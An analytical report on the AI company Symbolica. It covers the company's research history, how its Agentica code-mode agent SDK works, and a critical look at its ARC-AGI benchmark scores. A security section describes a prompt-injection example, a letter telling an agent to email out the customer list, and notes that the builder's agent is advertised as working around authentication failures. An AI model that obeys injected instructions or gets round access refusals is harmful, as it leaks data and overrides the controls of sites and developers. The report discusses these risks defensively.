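Goldman reported that the seed money was for testing category theory, and Baez repeated this in his post. Gavranović and Lessard corrected him the next day, saying that the money was for work on symbolic reasoning in general.

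Their version is more convincing, mainly because it includes a failure that the company had no need to mention. They had a motive for correcting the story, since they wanted readers to know that the interest in category theory was not a "singular whim", and Lessard joined too late to have seen the company's beginnings. But Goldman's statement of what the seed money was for is in her own words, not a quotation. She quotes Khosla as saying that Morgan "delivered that, very credibly", and that he then told Morgan to hire the best people in category theory. Baez explained to a puzzled reader that Morgan had delivered a written plan for using category theory in AI. Khosla may have described the earlier investment in terms of the idea he was now funding.

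The difference affects how one judges Morgan's record. In Goldman's version, he proposed an idea, tested it and earned a larger investment. In the research leads' version, his original idea failed, and the company raised more than 15 times as much money after about five months of work on a different one.

### The text model

The investors were paying for more than category theory. Gavranović and Lessard wrote that Symbolica's research engineers had independently made progress on a text-processing model that, unlike most GPT-style models, is not autoregressive, so it doesn't write one token at a time.

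An autoregressive model has to run 100 times to write 100 tokens. A model that fills in all 100 positions at once and then revises them nine times runs only ten times. But words chosen at the same time may not fit together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers. A model that chooses the first and second words independently, each with the right odds, will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. It then has to fix the mistake in later revisions. Gavranović and Lessard did not say how Symbolica's model worked or how it dealt with this problem.

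The category theorists planned to merge the engineers' work with their own. They expected category theory to give a formal account of how a model finds structure in data, and expected this to produce models that found more robust patterns and were easier to interpret and verify. In April 2024, the company had a mathematical programme that had not produced a trained model, and a text model that engineers had developed independently of the mathematics.

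It is unclear what became of the text model. Symbolica does not appear to have published a paper on it or released the coding assistant that Morgan had described to Tong. In an undated job advertisement from after the funding round, Symbolica sought a scientist to lead the development of its "cutting-edge formal language models". These could have been a continuation of the text model or something new for programming languages, which computer scientists call formal languages.

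### Building the research team

Symbolica began hiring as soon as it launched. Baez's post of 10 April listed six openings for category theorists, a large number for a company with 16 people. Symbolica's *Principal Category Theory Scientist* (2024) offered US$220,000 a year for one such post in Melbourne. Six salaries at that rate would total about $1.3 million a year, or 4% of the $31 million round, so the company could easily afford the mathematicians.

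In late May, Baez and Gavranović (2024) told the category theorists' forum in *Symbolica* that Dominic Verity had joined the company. Verity was a well-known category theorist who had also run equity derivatives trading at a bank and chaired the academic senate of Macquarie University in Sydney. In his recruiting email, which he signed as "Director of Symbolics", he described a laboratory of category theorists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and specialists in type theory, which studies what kinds of data each part of a program may accept. They would develop the theory and apply it to writing code and proving theorems. Applications closed on 9 June.

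Verity's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as interim director of research from May to August 2024, so he left within three months of the deadline for the jobs he had advertised. The word "interim" suggests that he may never have planned to stay long, and he was a professor at the Australian National University throughout. He gives no reason for leaving.

### Baez's account of the departures

Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, told Symbolica's story to other mathematicians as a cautionary tale. He wrote that Morgan hired Verity, Neil Ghani and other category theorists at the suggestion of Gavranović and Lessard. Ghani had supervised Gavranović's doctorate. But according to Baez, Morgan "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Baez wrote, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them summarily removed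 from his office. Another resigned. Baez did not say whom Morgan fired.

He also did not explain how he knew. He described many of the category theorists working in AI as his friends, so he may have heard only one side. He did not say when people left or how many. He wrote that nondisclosure agreements prevent those involved from talking publicly about it, so they can't confirm or correct his account. Neither Morgan nor anyone speaking for Symbolica replied in the comments under the post, and no other public reply from them is known.

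Some of what Baez wrote fits other evidence. Gavranović and Lessard had already said that the company started with hypergraphs, and Verity's dates show that at least one senior category theorist stayed only briefly. Baez also had no obvious grudge against the company, since he had helped it recruit ten months earlier.

Other parts of Baez's account fit the evidence less well. He wrote that the position paper pushed Symbolica in a new direction, but the research leads said that they began writing it after the company had changed direction. He concluded that once your idea has helped somebody to raise a lot of money, "they may be able to fire you". This credits the funding to category theory alone, although the research leads had also credited the text model. Morgan also expressed great confidence in the new approach at the launch, which is hard to reconcile with his never having believed in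 it. But a chief executive announcing a funding round would probably do that whatever his private doubts, so it is only weak evidence against Baez's account.

If Baez describes the disagreement correctly, it was more likely about which research the company should pay for than about whether category theory and graph rewriting were compatible. Mathematicians have used category theory to define graph rewriting since the 1970s, so a company could in principle have combined them. Baez's report is good enough evidence that some category theorists left after a conflict with Morgan. His descriptions of Morgan's motives and of the removal from the office are more doubtful, because they rest on his word alone.

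### Where the researchers went

Verity remains a professor at the Australian National University. Baez lists Ghani with Glaive, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit company that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Gavranović has moved there too. Glaive had support from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body with a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists Glaive's project, a programming language for category theory, as closed. Lessard did not leave Symbolica until October 2025, eight months after Baez's post, and is now a research fellow at Monash University in Australia. John Wilmes, who had led the research with them, went to the code-sharing site GitHub. It is not clear from these moves who left willingly.

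### Why agents?

A quarrel between Morgan and his category theorists could explain why some of them left, but not why the company turned to agents. If Morgan had simply won the argument that Baez describes, Symbolica would probably have gone back to hypergraphs. Instead it released software that runs on other companies' language models. It also didn't drop category theory when the disputed departures took place. Lessard was still there for most of 2025, and the company's website still describes research on a categorical architecture.

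Symbolica's job advertisements don't establish when its emphasis changed. *Finance Lead* describes the company as a research lab "pioneering the application of category theory". *Machine Learning Engineer*, for a post in its London office, promises "the new foundation for enterprise-scale AI". Neither advertisement has a date, and a company may well describe itself differently to finance and engineering candidates.

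A commercial explanation is at least as plausible as a personal one. Symbolica's coding assistant would have competed with general models that kept getting better at code. Software built on those models improves when they do, and Symbolica doesn't have to pay to train them. The category theory was still a long way from a product. When a reader asked in June 2025 which concrete problems in machine learning category theory was solving, Baez replied that he thought it was "better at solving abstract problems". Morgan would have had reason to look for something he could sell sooner, even if he and the mathematicians had been on excellent terms.

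## How does Agentica work?

Symbolica uses the name Agentica for two products. The Agentica SDK, a software development kit that came out in December 2025, lets programmers build agents that act by writing code. The Agentica builder, in beta since March 2026, offers such agents to people who don't program. Both are harnesses, meaning they supply a language model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The models are transformers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

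### Tool calls and code mode

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program to search a database or send an email. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, explains how this usually works. The developer gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. To use a tool, the model outputs a special token to start the request, the tool's name and inputs in JSON (a format for structured data), and another special token to end the request. The harness pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model processes to produce its next token.

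This works well for a question about today's temperature. For the temperature on every day of the month, the model may have to write out 30 nearly identical requests. If one tool needs the result of another, the model has to copy that result into the next request token by token, which takes time and allows mistakes. The descriptions of the tools take up space too. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* covers these costs for agents with hundreds or thousands of tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting agents to tools.)

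Code mode gives the model a single tool, which runs code. The harness turns every other tool into a function the code can call. For the month's temperatures, the model writes one short loop, and only what the code prints enters the context. Varda and Pai also think models do better this way because they have trained on code from millions of real projects, while the tool requests they have trained on are mostly artificial. That is plausible, but they give no measurements. Carey writes in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, that Anthropic explored the same idea independently. Anthropic describes the version it now offers customers in *Programmatic tool calling*.

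### Working with live objects

Symbolica credits Cloudflare and Anthropic with this earlier work in its launch post, *Beyond Code Mode* (2025). Symbolica's own agents work in a coding session that stays open, and they can handle a developer's objects as well as functions.

The session is a REPL, or read-eval-print loop, which runs each piece of code, shows the result and keeps the variables for the next piece. Cloudflare's 2025 design instead creates a new environment for each piece of code and discards it afterwards, along with its variables.

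An object combines data with functions that work on it. In one of Symbolica's examples, an agent gets a database object with a function for looking up a user. That function returns a user object, which has its own functions for finding the user's posts or deleting the user. The developer supplies only the database. The agent's scope, Symbolica's term for everything the agent can use, grows as functions return new objects. The agent can look up how an object works when it needs to, so a large library's full documentation doesn't have to go into the context at the start.

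Agents can therefore use many existing software libraries without a developer writing a tool for each function. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because he found command-line programs and ordinary libraries more effective.

The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the developer's program. Symbolica's *How It Works* explains that a protocol called Warp connects the two. When the agent calls one of the developer's functions, Warp sends the call to the developer's program, which runs it and returns a proxy, a lightweight stand-in for the result. If the agent passes the proxy to another of the developer's functions, Warp replaces it with the real object.

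### Finding three invoices among 10,000

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices, and a manager asks for the three largest unpaid ones. Each record contains a number, a customer, a date, an amount and a payment status, and takes about 50 tokens.

An ordinary tool that fetches the invoices would have to put all 10,000 records, about 500,000 tokens, into the model's context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives GPT-5's limit as 272,000 tokens. A model with a larger limit could take in all the records, but it would have to pick out the three largest amounts without sorting them, and models' answers tend to get worse as the context gets longer.

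With Agentica, the developer puts an object called `ledger` in the agent's scope and asks for a list of `Invoice` objects. The SDK sends the model the instruction, the descriptions of `ledger` and `Invoice`, and the type of result it must return. The model might then write:

```python
unpaid = [i for i in ledger.invoices() if not i.paid]
unpaid.sort(key=lambda i: i.amount, reverse=True)
return unpaid[:3]
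```

The first line calls `ledger.invoices()`, which Warp passes to the developer's program, and keeps the unpaid invoices. The second sorts them from largest to smallest, and the third returns the top three. The SDK checks that the result is a list of `Invoice` objects and passes it to the developer's program, which can use it immediately, for example to send reminders.

| Method | Records that enter the context | Approximate tokens |
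|---|---|---|
| Tool that fetches all the invoices | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Tool that accepts a database query | 3 | 150 |
| Code mode, printing the result | 3 | 150 |
| Agentica, printing the result | 3 | 150 |
| Agentica, returning the result without printing it | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary tool calls can thus be just as efficient if the developer has provided the right tool. Code helps most when nobody foresaw the question, or when the answer combines several sources. A disadvantage of keeping the records out of the context is that the model can't notice anything odd about an invoice it never prints.

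If the manager next asks for the total of the unpaid invoices, the variable `unpaid` is still available. Symbolica's *Runtime as Context* (2026) reports a test of this advantage, in which Agentica and Deep Agents, an ordinary tool-calling agent from the software company LangChain, answered six consecutive questions about payment risks using the same model and tools. Over four runs, Agentica got all 24 answers right and Deep Agents got 19. The fourth question asked for an average over a subset of the payments. Agentica filtered the data it already had and got the correct answer, $93.54. In the run that Symbolica illustrates, Deep Agents worked from its earlier outputs without running a new query and got $28.64.

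The last two questions depended on the fourth, so a mistake there could make three answers wrong. Symbolica also chose the questions, and the comparison doesn't show whether Agentica beats other kinds of code mode. In the launch post, the company reported results from a larger test, BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a collection of documents. GPT-5 scored 77.11% with Agentica and 73.25% without it, using the same search tools.

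### What does a type check guarantee?

The SDK also lets a programmer write a function without writing its steps. The programmer specifies the types of the inputs and output and describes the task, and a model does the work each time the program calls the function. According to Symbolica's *Agentica Python SDK*, the software enforces the types while the program runs, so the agent can finish only by returning a value of the right type or raising an error. Other code can then rely on getting, for example, an invoice object rather than text describing an invoice.

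The check doesn't guarantee that the program returns the right invoices. Suppose some of the 10,000 invoices are in yen and the rest in pounds. The code above compares only the numbers, so an invoice for 900,000 yen ranks above one for £20,000, although it is worth much less. The result is still a list of three `Invoice` objects, so it passes the check, just as the hospital's network can satisfy its constraint and still be wrong.

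Developers can add stricter rules. Symbolica's documentation gives the example of a program that extracts a rating and a sentiment from a product review. The program rejects a rating of four or five stars combined with a negative sentiment, and the agent receives the error message and tries again. This catches some mistakes, but customers do write reviews like "Five stars for the courier, but the kettle leaks". If the model correctly reports five stars and a negative sentiment, the rule pushes it towards a wrong answer.

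Rules are much more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a type accepts only completed sudoku grids that follow sudoku's rules and match the given numbers, any grid the agent returns is a correct solution. The developer could check the three invoices against every other unpaid invoice, but the check would have to convert the currencies, which is the step the model left out. Nobody has a rule that separates all the good replies to a customer's complaint from the bad ones.

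### Recursive language models

Sorting and filtering don't help when the answer depends on what a text means. Suppose the manager wants to know which of 10,000 letters dispute a bill. A search for the word "dispute" would miss "I never ordered this". The agent can instead write a loop that sends the letters to a model 100 at a time and collects the answers in a variable. If each letter has 200 tokens, each of the 100 calls processes 20,000 tokens. The main agent's context needs to contain only the code and whatever it prints.

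Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call their version of this a recursive language model (RLM). The harness puts the user's whole prompt into a variable in a REPL and gives the main model only a few facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. Each call can itself go to an RLM, which may divide its piece further. The harness also cuts off long printouts, so the main model has to leave long texts in variables. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) sets the limit at 20,000 characters per block of code. When the code sets a variable named Final, the harness returns its value as the answer.

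Parts of this were not new. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described a coding session that could open another for a subtask. Zhang and colleagues stress that an RLM keeps the prompt itself outside the context and can call a model from inside a loop, so the main model doesn't have to write out each request.

The RLM tests used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the further calls. In these tests, BrowseComp-Plus required combining information from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG required classifying nearly every entry in a long list by its meaning, and OOLONG-Pairs required comparing nearly every pair of entries.

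| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| REPL without further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit into its context. Putting the documents in a variable produced nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark. The extra calls mattered more for the other two tasks, where code without them could only search for keywords.

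More calls can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about software fell from 66.0 without further calls to 44.0 with up to three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues blame the model's poorer results at greater depths on its more frequent syntax errors. On a set of long reasoning problems, an RLM raised GPT-5.2's chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%.

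Costs also vary between runs. The typical RLM run cost less than the typical run of the model alone, but the RLM's average cost was higher because it struggled in a few runs. Zhang and colleagues list exploding costs from such calls as an unsolved problem.

An Agentica agent can do the same if the developer puts `spawn`, the function that creates agents, in its scope. In the launch post, Symbolica already described agents that search through long prompts and send parts of a table to sub-agents. It used the term RLM when it announced its ARC-AGI-2 results in February 2026. Agentica can give a sub-agent live objects, such as one user's account, as well as text.

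This weakens the case for a new architecture. Gavranović's main example of what transformers fail to learn was structured recursion. In an RLM, the transformer writes the procedure and Python carries it out, as reliably for a million items as for ten. The model still has to write the right procedure, and errors in the separate calls accumulate. If each of 100 calls is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. Even so, the method lets existing models avoid much of the problem.

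### Running code that a model has written

A model can write harmful code by mistake, or because the text it processes contains hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For example, one of the 10,000 letters might contain an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

On Symbolica's platform, each agent's code runs in a sandbox inside a small virtual machine, which should stop the code from damaging the server or reading other customers' data. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* points out that developers then have to trust the sandbox and may have to debug code the model wrote.

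The sandbox also doesn't control what the agent does with the objects in its scope, because those objects' functions run in the developer's program. In Symbolica's example, the agent that can look up users can also delete them. If the agent that processes the letters has a function for sending email, it can leak the customer list with a call the developer has allowed.

In its documentation, Symbolica advises developers never to give an agent a password or access key, and instead to pass it software that is already logged in. It also recommends giving the agent an open file rather than the file's location, because an agent given the location could move through the folders and read or delete other files.

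One of the documented safeguards is weak. The sample code for answering questions from a database rejects any request that contains "drop", "delete", "truncate", "insert" or "update". This blocks the harmless question "Which orders had a late update?" but lets through "Remove every customer". The sample also instructs the model to write only queries that read data, but the model may not follow that instruction. A read-only database account would be safer.

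The Agentica builder makes these precautions harder to follow. Its users describe a task in plain English and connect their accounts, and the agent can then keep working in the background. Symbolica advertises that the agent will often work around problems, including authentication failures. That is convenient if a website has changed its login page, but dangerous if the site is refusing access for a good reason. Many of these users can't check the agent's code, and a plain English request doesn't include the type of result the agent must return.

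### What is left of the 2024 plan?

On its home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, Symbolica links Agentica to its earlier research through "types and composition", which it calls two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory. The link is real because types and the functions between them behave like the objects and arrows of a category.

But programmers compose typed functions every day without category theory. Symbolica explains Agentica in ordinary programming terms, without the algebras and parametric maps that distinguished the 2024 paper. A function that relies on a language model also isn't quite a mathematical function, because the same input can give different outputs. Category theorists can describe this with a monad for probabilities, like the one in *NeSyCat*, but doing so wouldn't make the outputs more reliable.

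Agentica also constrains a model's output, whereas Gavranović and colleagues hoped to build networks that could learn only well-typed functions. In Agentica, the model can produce anything, and ordinary software then rejects results of the wrong type. This has the practical advantage of working with existing models straight away. One of Symbolica's sample programs uses Claude Opus 4.5 to plan research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry it out and GPT-4.1 to add citations. But checking the output doesn't reduce the data or computing power needed to train those models.

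The agents are somewhat easier to inspect than a model that only gives an answer, because the SDK can keep a record of the code they write. Someone reading that record could see that the invoice program ignores currencies, but not why the model wrote it that way. And when the agent uses another model to judge whether a letter disputes a bill, that judgement still happens inside a transformer.

Agentica does not meet Symbolica's own standard for the reasoning engine the company set out to build. Symbolica writes on its home page that such an engine must combine symbolic and neural intelligence "within the architecture itself", whereas Agentica puts the symbolic part in a program around the model. The page also describes category-theoretic models in the present tense, but Symbolica does not appear to have released one. Agentica still reflects the company's aim of joining flexible networks to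 exact programs, and its interest in types and composition.

### The company in 2026

The SDK's first public version was 0.3.0. Version 0.4.0, which accompanied the February 2026 post on ARC-AGI-2, let agents work with entire Python libraries for numerical data and removed the limit of 128 agents running at once. Symbolica also released the Python and TypeScript kits and the server software under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell them. Version 0.4.0 was still the latest version listed in the release notes in late August.

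The latest traceable product is the builder, from March 2026. Symbolica's examples include an agent that tracks flats for rent in San Francisco, one that manages a team's travel and one that looks for designer sales in London. In August the company still offered the builder on its home page and listed offices in San Francisco and London.

Symbolica's last known funding round was $31 million in April 2024. The company has advertised for an AI agent engineer, which fits its change of product, but there is no public figure for how many people it employs or is hiring. No launch, funding round or hiring announcement could be found after August 2026, though Symbolica is private and may have raised money or changed its plans without announcing it.

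## What do its ARC-AGI scores show?

Symbolica's main public evidence for Agentica comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something unfamiliar from very little information. In February 2026 the company reported a score of 85.28% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, and in March it reported 36.08% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. Both scores came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in harnesses that Symbolica built with its SDK. Both were on public tasks, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, bases its official scores on tasks it withholds.

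### Puzzles and games

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, followed by an input whose output is missing. The solver must find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to the last one. In an invented example, every input has several grey shapes, some with holes, and a row of coloured cells along the top. In the outputs, shapes with one hole take the first colour in the row, shapes with two holes take the second, and shapes without holes disappear. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about five minutes on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

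An agent that can run code can write its guess as a program and try it on the examples. If it wrongly guesses that size determines the colour, at least one example will probably come out wrong, and the agent can look at the wrong cells and try again. But a rule can fit every example and still be wrong. If the larger shapes in the examples all happen to have more holes, a rule based on size and a rule based on holes will both fit, and the wrong one may fail on the last input.

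An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and moves again. Nobody explains the controls, the objects or the goal. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the game ft09, in which small patterned tiles specify which neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ. The player has to discover this by experiment. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

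The foundation made 135 of these games. It published 25, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its prize competition. The public games are deliberately easier than the withheld ones and have little in common with them. The foundation never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

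### Scoring against people

An agent gets credit for a level only if it completes it, and the credit depends on how many actions it took. *VISTA* (2026) gives the current formula as

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Thinking and running code cost nothing here, because only moves in the game count.

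Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. The overall score is the average across all games.

The scoring rules were stricter at the launch in March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was then the second-best of ten first-time players, with no extra credit for beating it. By the April revision, the foundation had switched the baseline to roughly the median player among those who finished the level. Symbolica published its score on launch day, presumably under the stricter rules, and the same moves would score at least as much today.

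ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives humans a score of 100%, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score that high. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of the ten people who tested it completed it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Symbolica's 36% is 12 percentage points below that estimate, so it is much closer to typical human performance than the 100% figure suggests.

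### February: ARC-AGI-2

Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares three models with and without Agentica on the 120 public evaluation puzzles. The agents had two attempts at each puzzle and could create up to nine sub-agents per attempt.

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
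| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% (107 puzzles) | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

The gain of about 10 points for GPT-5.2 is uncertain because the model's score without Agentica, 59.81%, covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. Symbolica discloses this and gives a score of 53.33% for all 120. Both percentages correspond to 64 solved puzzles, so the second counts the 13 missing puzzles as failures. If the model had solved all 13, it would have scored 64%. The true gain is therefore between 6 and 17 points.

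Agentica removed about 30% of the failures with both models, cutting them from 72% of the puzzles to 50% for Opus 4.5 and from 21% to 15% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 gained only 6 points, compared with 21 for Opus 4.5, but it also had much less room to improve, so its smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that better models need the harness less.

For Opus 4.6, the harness added roughly $376 to the cost of the whole set and solved seven or eight more puzzles, or about $50 for each additional puzzle. With Opus 4.5, Agentica cost nearly eight times as much as the model alone. Symbolica estimated the costs for both Claude models by assuming that 85% of the input would qualify for the provider's discount on recently processed text. Part of the gain in score may come from the extra computing, and a fairer comparison would spend the same amount on the model alone, for example on more reasoning or more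 candidate answers.

Symbolica calls the ability to create sub-agents a "key differentiating capability", but its own figures suggest that this contributed little. It notes that another team's harness, which gave GPT-5.2 a persistent Python session but no sub-agents, scored 68.33%. Agentica scored 70.27%, a difference of about two puzzles. With Opus 4.5, Agentica made the largest gain in the table but used an average of only 1.4 agents per attempt, including the main one. Most of the benefit probably came from writing programs and testing them on the examples.

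The puzzles have also been online since 2025, and models may have trained on them or on imitations. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. Training on such puzzles would help a model with or without a harness, so the possibility casts more doubt on the 85.28% score than on the improvement from 79.03%.

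### March: ARC-AGI-3

On 25 March, the day the foundation launched the new benchmark, Symbolica published *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Opus 4.6 with Agentica scored 36.08% on the 25 public games for $1,005, passing 113 of 182 levels and completing seven games. Symbolica called the score "unverified", meaning the foundation had not checked it. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the same games. Symbolica notes that one game, cn04, had fewer playable levels than the human data listed.

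The 25 scores add up to 901.92, and dividing by 25 gives 36.08. They vary enormously.

| Games | Range of scores | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best eight | 65.33 to 97.60 | 615.19 | 68% |
| Middle nine | 15.56 to 49.35 | 257.31 | 29% |
| Worst eight | 0.22 to 8.70 | 29.42 | 3% |

The harness worked out some games nearly as well as the baseline player and made almost no progress in others, so it did not play consistently at about a third of human efficiency.

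The agent passed 62% of the levels but scored only 36%, because slow solutions earn little and the levels it missed came late in the games, where the weights are largest. In the game wa30, for example, it scored 22.22%, or 10/45, which is the maximum for completing the first four of nine levels. It solved those four efficiently and lost the rest of the score by not finishing the other five.

### What did the model score without Agentica?

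Symbolica compared its result with the score of Opus 4.6 alone, 0.25% for $8,900, and plotted both in a chart for the public set. But the two scores come from different games. The 0.25% comes from the foundation's launch paper, according to The Decoder, and the foundation obtained its launch scores on the 55 semi-private games. The April revision lists 0.50% for Opus 4.6.

If the $8,900 belongs to the same test, it covered 55 games, while Symbolica's $1,005 covered 25. That works out to about $162 and $40 per game, so Agentica cost about a quarter as much per game, although its total cost was about a ninth. The model also ran at its maximum reasoning setting in the foundation's test and one setting lower in Symbolica's.

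An easier set of games can't explain most of the difference in score. With the foundation's harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so its public score was 1.7 times as high. Even if Opus 4.6's public score were ten times its semi-private score, the model alone would have scored only 5% on the public games.

Two harnesses, Agentica and one from Duke University, enabled Opus 4.6 to play one game well but not another. The foundation reports that the model scored 0.0% on a variant of tr87 by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. With Agentica, it scored 69.21% on tr87. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with the Duke harness and 0.22% with Agentica.

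### Was the harness made for the benchmark?

The argument began on the forum Hacker News, where the user lairv noted in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that a score with a harness doesn't qualify for the official leaderboard. lairv also linked to a post in which Symbolica denied that its harness was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific though, just read through the prompts", and linked to Symbolica's published code. Several other readers agreed, and one wrote that the prompt had "a ton of knowledge encoded about the tasks at hand".

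The best defence came from a developer who had worked on early versions of Agentica but not on the ARC-AGI agents. The developer wrote that the SDK is general, but users have to connect it to a particular application and tell the agent how best to use the tools. The developer described the aim for ARC-AGI-3 as giving the agent a simple, efficient way to play the games "short of telling the agent any solutions".

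In this defence, Symbolica concedes much of Chollet's point. The prompts and the division of labour are both designed for these games, whether or not the prompts contain solutions. The main agent never plays, but sends out sub-agents that return short summaries of their findings. Symbolica labelled the system "the Agentica ARC-AGI-3 agent" in its own chart. Its denial is correct for the SDK but wrong, or at best badly worded, for the program that got the score.

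The foundation distinguishes between two ways a harness can be specific. Task-specific overfitting means tailoring a system to particular games and then testing it on those games, for example with a prompt that explains the patterned tiles of ft09. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by advising it to test every control early and to expect a new complication on each level. This could help with games that nobody on the team has seen, but not with unrelated tasks such as sorting invoices.

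The scores allow a rough test of whether Symbolica tailored its harness to particular games. Only three games were public before the launch, and the foundation reports that Symbolica's harness solved all three. They were almost certainly ls20, ft09 and vc33, which the foundation names as the games on which researchers built early harnesses, so Symbolica could have tailored its harness to them. On launch day the harness scored 7.13% on ls20, 77.59% on ft09 and 17.14% on vc33, an average of 34.0%. It averaged 36.4% on the other 22 games.

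Leaving out the three older games hardly changes the overall score, so tailoring to them can't account for it. The other games came out on the day Symbolica published its score, so the company had little time to tailor the harness to them, unless it had seen them early.

But three games are too few to rule out tailoring. Scores vary so much between games that the average of three picked at random would typically differ from the overall average by about 17 points. The three may also be harder than the rest, in which case tailoring could have raised their scores from, say, 15% to 34%. The test also can't detect domain-specific overfitting, which was Chollet's actual complaint, because general advice about ARC-AGI-3 would help with all 25 games.

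Symbolica could have answered it by removing all advice about the games from the agent's prompts and running it again, or by asking the foundation to run the agent on the withheld set. Good results on public games don't reliably carry over to withheld ones. ARC Prize reports that one 2026 prize winner found that tests on the public games were a poor guide to scores on the competition leaderboard.

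Symbolica described its score more accurately after the launch. The first version of the post called it an "unverified competition score", although the competition uses games that Symbolica didn't have. The post mentioned 25 games and a "public eval set" only in passing. By 1 April, the summary on Symbolica's blog described the score as a result "on the ARC-AGI-3 public evaluation set", but still compared it with the scores of models alone without saying that those came from different games.

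### Later scores

By the end of the summer, several systems had scored higher than Symbolica's, but many comparisons between them mix results from different test sets or harnesses.

| System | Reported in 2026 | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Semi-private | Foundation's standard | 0.50% (April revision) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Public | Symbolica's | 36.08% |
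| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Semi-private | Foundation's standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | Foundation's standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | OpenAI's, with two API settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Semi-private | Foundation's standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | August | Public | Agno's, reusing earlier runs | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | Foundation's standard | 62.7% |
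| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two models from the spring still scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Opus 5 later scored 30.2% without a special harness. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 90.4%, higher than Opus 4.6 with Agentica, although Symbolica ran Agentica on the public puzzles.

The models may have had special preparation too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. That difference doesn't show what Anthropic trained on. A laboratory can build into a model's parameters the kind of knowledge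 that Chollet objected to in Symbolica's prompts, but outsiders can read only the prompts.

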